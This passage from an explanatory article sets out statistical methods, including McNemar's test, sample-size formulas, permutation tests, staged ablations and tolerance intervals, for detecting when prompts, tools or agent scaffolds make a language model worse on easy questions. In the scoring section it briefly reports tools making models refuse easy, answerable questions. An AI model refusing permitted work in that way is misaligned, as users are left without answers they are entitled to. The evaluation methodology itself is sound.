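A team can detect a regression by giving the bare model and the scaffolded model the same easy questions and comparing the results question by question. If the scaffolded model loses many more correct answers than it gains, the scaffold is doing harm. A few hundred questions are enough to detect a loss of about 3 points, but detecting a loss of 1 point takes more than 2,000. Such tests are cheap because easy questions are short. At the Claude Opus 5.5 price given in the first section, adding the standard browser tools to 500 questions costs about $13.

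### Choosing the questions

The test needs questions that the bare model nearly always answers correctly. One correct answer doesn't establish this, because the model may have been lucky. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of answering each of 800 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of 200 others. In one run, it would answer about 892 correctly, including about 100 of the harder ones. If it answered those 892 again, it would get only about 93.5% right. Comparing a scaffolded run with the original 100% would therefore show a loss of about 6.5 points even if the scaffold did nothing.

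Requiring five correct answers out of five leaves about 767 questions, only 6 of them hard. The model would answer about 98.6% of those 767 correctly on the next run. The team can remove the remaining bias by using the first five runs only to choose the questions, then running the bare model again for the comparison. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) also uses past runs to choose tasks and evaluates the choice only on later runs.

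Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change, since they cost money and add little information. That suits their aim of testing whether compression makes a model worse. On MMLU-Pro, they removed the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong in ten slightly randomised runs. This nearly halved the set but kept 86% to 89% of the answers that compression changed.

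However, a scaffold can break answers that are otherwise stable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered almost all of Paturi and colleagues' questions correctly without a tool, but failed three-quarters of them with one. Dropping the stable questions would therefore remove the ones that matter most here. The set should also include easy questions close to the scaffold's own subject, where Paturi and colleagues found some of the worst losses. For the travel agency, that means geography questions as well as arithmetic.

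### Running and scoring both versions

The scaffold and the baseline need the same model version, reasoning effort, temperature and token limit. The same model name doesn't guarantee the same version. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that some providers change the model behind a name without notice. Alternating runs of the two on the same day is therefore safer than comparing today's scaffold with last month's baseline.

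The same grader should score both versions, preferably once strictly and once ignoring formatting. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared two OpenAI models and found that the score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the grader tolerated differences in format. The larger drop is the relevant one if another program has to read the answers, but a person reading them might notice no difference.

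Refusals should count as wrong answers, since the bare model has already shown that it can answer these questions. Some tool-use benchmarks instead count a refusal as correct restraint, which can hide a regression. Scoring only the answered questions can hide it too, and *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) explains why this misleads when the change under test also affects which questions get answered. If a tool makes a model refuse 35 of 100 easy questions and it answers the other 65 correctly, it scores 100% on answered questions.

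### McNemar's test

Once both versions have answered every question, the team counts the lost and gained answers. If the scaffold makes no difference, a changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, published in 1947, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With *b* answers lost, *c* gained and *b* larger than *c*, the exact two-sided version is

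p = 2 × [C(*n*, *b*) + C(*n*, *b* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* = *b* + *c*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* changed answers to be the lost ones.

Suppose the scaffold loses 4 answers and gains 1 among 100 questions. If losses and gains were equally likely, those five changes could fall in 32 ways, of which 5 have four losses and 1 has five. The two-sided p-value is 2 × 6/32 = 0.375, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. If the scaffold instead loses 20 and gains 5 among 500 questions, 68,406 of the 33,554,432 possible sequences have at least 20 losses, and the p-value is about 0.004.

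| Questions | Lost | Gained | Net loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 3 points | 0.375 |
| 500 | 20 | 5 | 3 points | 0.004 |

The net loss is the same in both cases, but only the larger test provides good evidence of harm. The smaller test doesn't show that the scaffold is harmless. With only five changed answers, no result could reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because even five losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.0625. Six losses and no gains give 0.031.

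Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too cautious and recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives p-values of about 0.22 and 0.0025 here, so the conclusions don't change. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which halves the exact p-values. That is reasonable if the team decides before seeing the results to look only for losses.

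Comparing the two overall scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would waste much of this information. Kübler and colleagues calculate that doing so would make the uncertainty in a typical comparison look about 2.2 times as large as it is. With paired results on about 20,000 questions, they could detect a loss as small as 0.3 points.

### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the loss and on how many answers change in either direction. A formula from Kübler and colleagues, adapted to a two-sided test, gives the approximate number for an 80% chance of detecting a real loss at the 0.05 threshold:

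questions needed ≈ 7.85 × (share of answers that change) / (net loss)²

If the scaffold also gains 1% of answers, the numbers are:

| Net loss | Answers lost | Answers gained | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 11% | 1% | about 90 |
| 5 points | 6% | 1% | about 220 |
| 3 points | 4% | 1% | about 440 |
| 2 points | 3% | 1% | about 780 |
| 1 point | 2% | 1% | about 2,350 |

The exact test needs slightly more questions. Random changes in answers also raise the number needed, because they add losses and gains that the scaffold didn't cause. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with an identical command, 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong. If 10% of answers changed instead of 5%, detecting a 3-point loss would take about 870 questions.

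### What repeated runs add

Even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, scores vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two coding scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each on 500 software tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. In two runs of one task at temperature zero, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. It then wrote "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second, looked in different places, and solved the task only in the second run.

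These tasks were hard for the models, which makes scores noisier. If each of 500 questions has a 50% chance of success, the score typically varies by about 2.2 points between runs. With a 98% chance, it varies by about 0.6 points, so the same number of easy questions can reveal a smaller loss.

Repeated runs reduce the noise further, but five runs of 100 questions are not equivalent to 500 different questions. If one question confuses the scaffolded model, the model may fail it all five times, and McNemar's test would wrongly count these as five independent losses. A better method is to average the runs for each question and use a permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. A program randomly swaps the "bare" and "scaffolded" labels within each question thousands of times and counts how often the resulting loss is at least as large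 as the observed one.

Finding out which questions got worse takes many more runs than finding out whether the scaffold does harm overall. With ten runs per version, a question would have to fall from ten correct answers to five for the difference to be statistically significant on its own. Xu and Wu ran each model 50 times on each of 900 questions. They found that GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on difficult mathematics but did reliably worse on 6% of the problems.

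A single run doesn't reliably show whether a model's performance on a particular question has changed. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of a small Llama model using ten answers per question. A single run of each version missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were probably noise. Cacioli suggests that three answers per question are usually enough, but on most of the study's questions, the models were either always right or always wrong.

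Testing each task separately can also be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point loss on one task takes about 100 runs, so a suite of 50 tasks needs 5,000. At $5 to $15 for a complex agent run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Pooling results from many easy questions is far cheaper when the team only needs to know whether the scaffold hurts performance on average.

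### Finding the cause

If the scaffolded version is worse, the team can add the scaffold's parts in stages and see where the score drops. Every version should answer the same questions.

| Version | What the model receives | What a loss suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The question | This is the baseline |
| Neutral text | The question and unrelated text as long as the scaffold's | Compared with the bare model: length does harm |
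| Descriptions only | The real prompt and tool schemas, with tool calls disabled | Compared with neutral text: the wording does harm |
| Full scaffold | Everything, with working tools | Compared with descriptions only: calls, results or extra steps do harm |

For example, scores of 98%, 98%, 88% and 89% would suggest that the wording of the prompt or schemas caused the drop. Scores of 98%, 98%, 97% and 88% would suggest that the problem arises once the model can use the tools.

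The neutral text should be ordinary prose, like the control instructions in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026). That paper tested instructions for data analysis against instructions for arranging an office supply station, which had the same layout and a token count within 1% of the original's. Masked text and thousands of spaces are poor substitutes, because they can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to length.

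In the third version, the model should be unable to call tools. A broken tool that returns nothing hurts performance by itself, which was the problem with the stub in Zhang and colleagues' decomposition of tool use. Some model providers offer a setting that forbids calls, but the team should check the input token count to confirm that the tool schemas are still in the prompt.

If the prompt's wording caused the regression, removing one line at a time can identify the harmful part, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's length limit. This is slow with a long prompt, and running many tests produces false alarms. If none of 100 lines made any difference, about five would still appear to make one at the 0.05 threshold. The team should retest any suspect line on new questions.

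Delta debugging, a method from software testing, often needs fewer tests than checking each line separately. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies it to the descriptions of agents' skills, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) to the examples in a prompt. The method splits the text in half and tests each half separately. If either half causes the failure, it discards the other and splits again. If neither does, it tries removing smaller pieces until every remaining piece is necessary for the failure. With one harmful line among 64, this takes at most 12 tests. It can also find two lines that do harm only in combination. Line-by-line testing would identify both lines but would not show that they do harm only together.

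### Simple baselines for complicated agents

A team of agents also needs a compute-matched baseline. The simplest is to run one agent as many times as the team's token budget allows and take the most common answer. If the team beats a single run but not this baseline, its advantage probably comes from the extra attempts, as in many of the comparisons that *PACE* re-examined. If the team does worse than a single run, the multi-agent setup is hurting performance.

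Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, a paper that first appeared in 2024, made the case for such baselines. They tested three elaborate coding agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their code, searched through alternative solutions or reflected on their mistakes. The researchers compared them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their own and with three simple strategies:

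- Retry: run the model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests.
- Warming: do the same, but raise the temperature from 0 to 0.5 so that the attempts differ more.
- Escalation: start with a cheap model and move to more expensive ones when the code fails.

Warming, a much simpler scaffold, was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. The researchers knew of no earlier paper that compared a new agent with any of the three simple baselines on HumanEval. Their results don't show that planning or reflection made the models worse, and they note that such methods might be more useful on harder programming tasks.

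Many of the same researchers then built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to make comparisons easier to reproduce. Its shared harness runs different agents on hundreds of virtual machines and records their costs, and a language model searches the logs for unusual behaviour. The study includes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total.

Its best-known finding concerns reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. According to the abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most cases, and Albayaydh and colleagues repeat this. But the claim in the results section is weaker, because it counts accuracy that was "equal or lower", which occurred in 21 of 36 comparisons. Even if all 21 had been drops, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The finding is therefore good evidence that more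 reasoning doesn't reliably help these agents, but weak evidence that it hurts them. Either way, a team that changes the reasoning effort when it adds a scaffold can't tell which change caused a drop in accuracy.

Reading the logs also uncovered faults that were not visible in the scores. One benchmark required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold required them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer. In another case, a scaffold's examples contained test questions, which invalidated its results. Reading the lost answers in a simple-task test should catch many such problems.

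The leaderboard doesn't test for regressions on simple tasks, because it mainly compares models that all run inside a scaffold, and its benchmarks are hard. On ScienceAgentBench, for instance, GPT-5 and o4-mini each scored only 30%.

### What easy questions miss

Short questions can't reveal harm that builds up over a long session. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of tasks in a short session but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history. A test that started a new session for every question would also have missed the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in resumed Claude Code sessions. A team can catch some of these problems by asking its easy questions at the end of long recorded sessions.

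Some harm appears only on difficult tasks, possibly including the harm from Claude Code's word limit. Easy tasks also can't show what a scaffold is good for, so a team needs a set of hard tasks too and should report the easy and hard results separately.

### Setting a tolerance

A scaffold that is very useful on hard tasks may be worth a small loss on easy ones. Before running the test, the team should decide how large a loss it will accept. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that companies advertising "negligible degradation" need to support the claim with a stated margin, a statistical test and a large enough sample.

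Bhardwaj's method has three possible verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. One way to apply them is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the net loss. With *b* answers lost and *c* gained among *N* questions, it is approximately

(*b* − *c*)/*N* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*

The scaffold passes if the whole interval is below the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the team needs more data. These are the verdicts for the two results from McNemar's test:

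| Result | Net loss (95% interval) | Tolerance of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lost, 1 gained, 100 questions | 3.0 points (−1.3 to 7.3) | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 20 lost, 5 gained, 500 questions | 3.0 points (1.1 to 4.9) | Fail | Inconclusive | Pass |

A loss can thus be statistically significant and still acceptable. Treating a non-significant result as a pass would be a mistake, because it would reward teams for running tests too small to detect a loss.

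The right tolerance depends on how many people a loss in accuracy affects and how much each wrong answer matters. If the travel agency receives 10,000 easy questions a day, each percentage point of accuracy lost means 100 more wrong answers a day. That might be tolerable for questions about capitals but not for questions about visa rules.

Average accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether to keep a scaffold. In the routing example from the previous section, the scaffold added 60 points on the 30% of questions that were hard, so it would raise average accuracy unless it lost more than about 25 points on the easy ones. Few companies would accept a loss that large, especially if they could avoid most of it by rewording a tool description or sending easy questions to the bare model.

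A strict tolerance requires a large test. If 2% of answers change at random, the test needs about 1,570 questions to give a completely harmless scaffold an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 1 point.

Small losses can also accumulate. Five successive edits to a prompt could each lose 1 point and pass, so the team should compare every new version with both the original baseline and the previous version. *TAME* (2026) tested a related safeguard on a program that edits prompts automatically, under deliberately noisy conditions. When the program accepted any edit that appeared to help, 45% of the accepted edits brought no real gain, and in 7 of 10 runs it deployed a prompt that scored more than 0.02 below an earlier one.

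Requiring an apparent gain of at least one standard error, a measure of typical chance variation, prevented all such falls. The final improvement was about the same, with a third as many edits. Requiring two standard errors also prevented the falls, but the final score was 0.02 lower, and the program accepted no edits in 2 of 10 runs.
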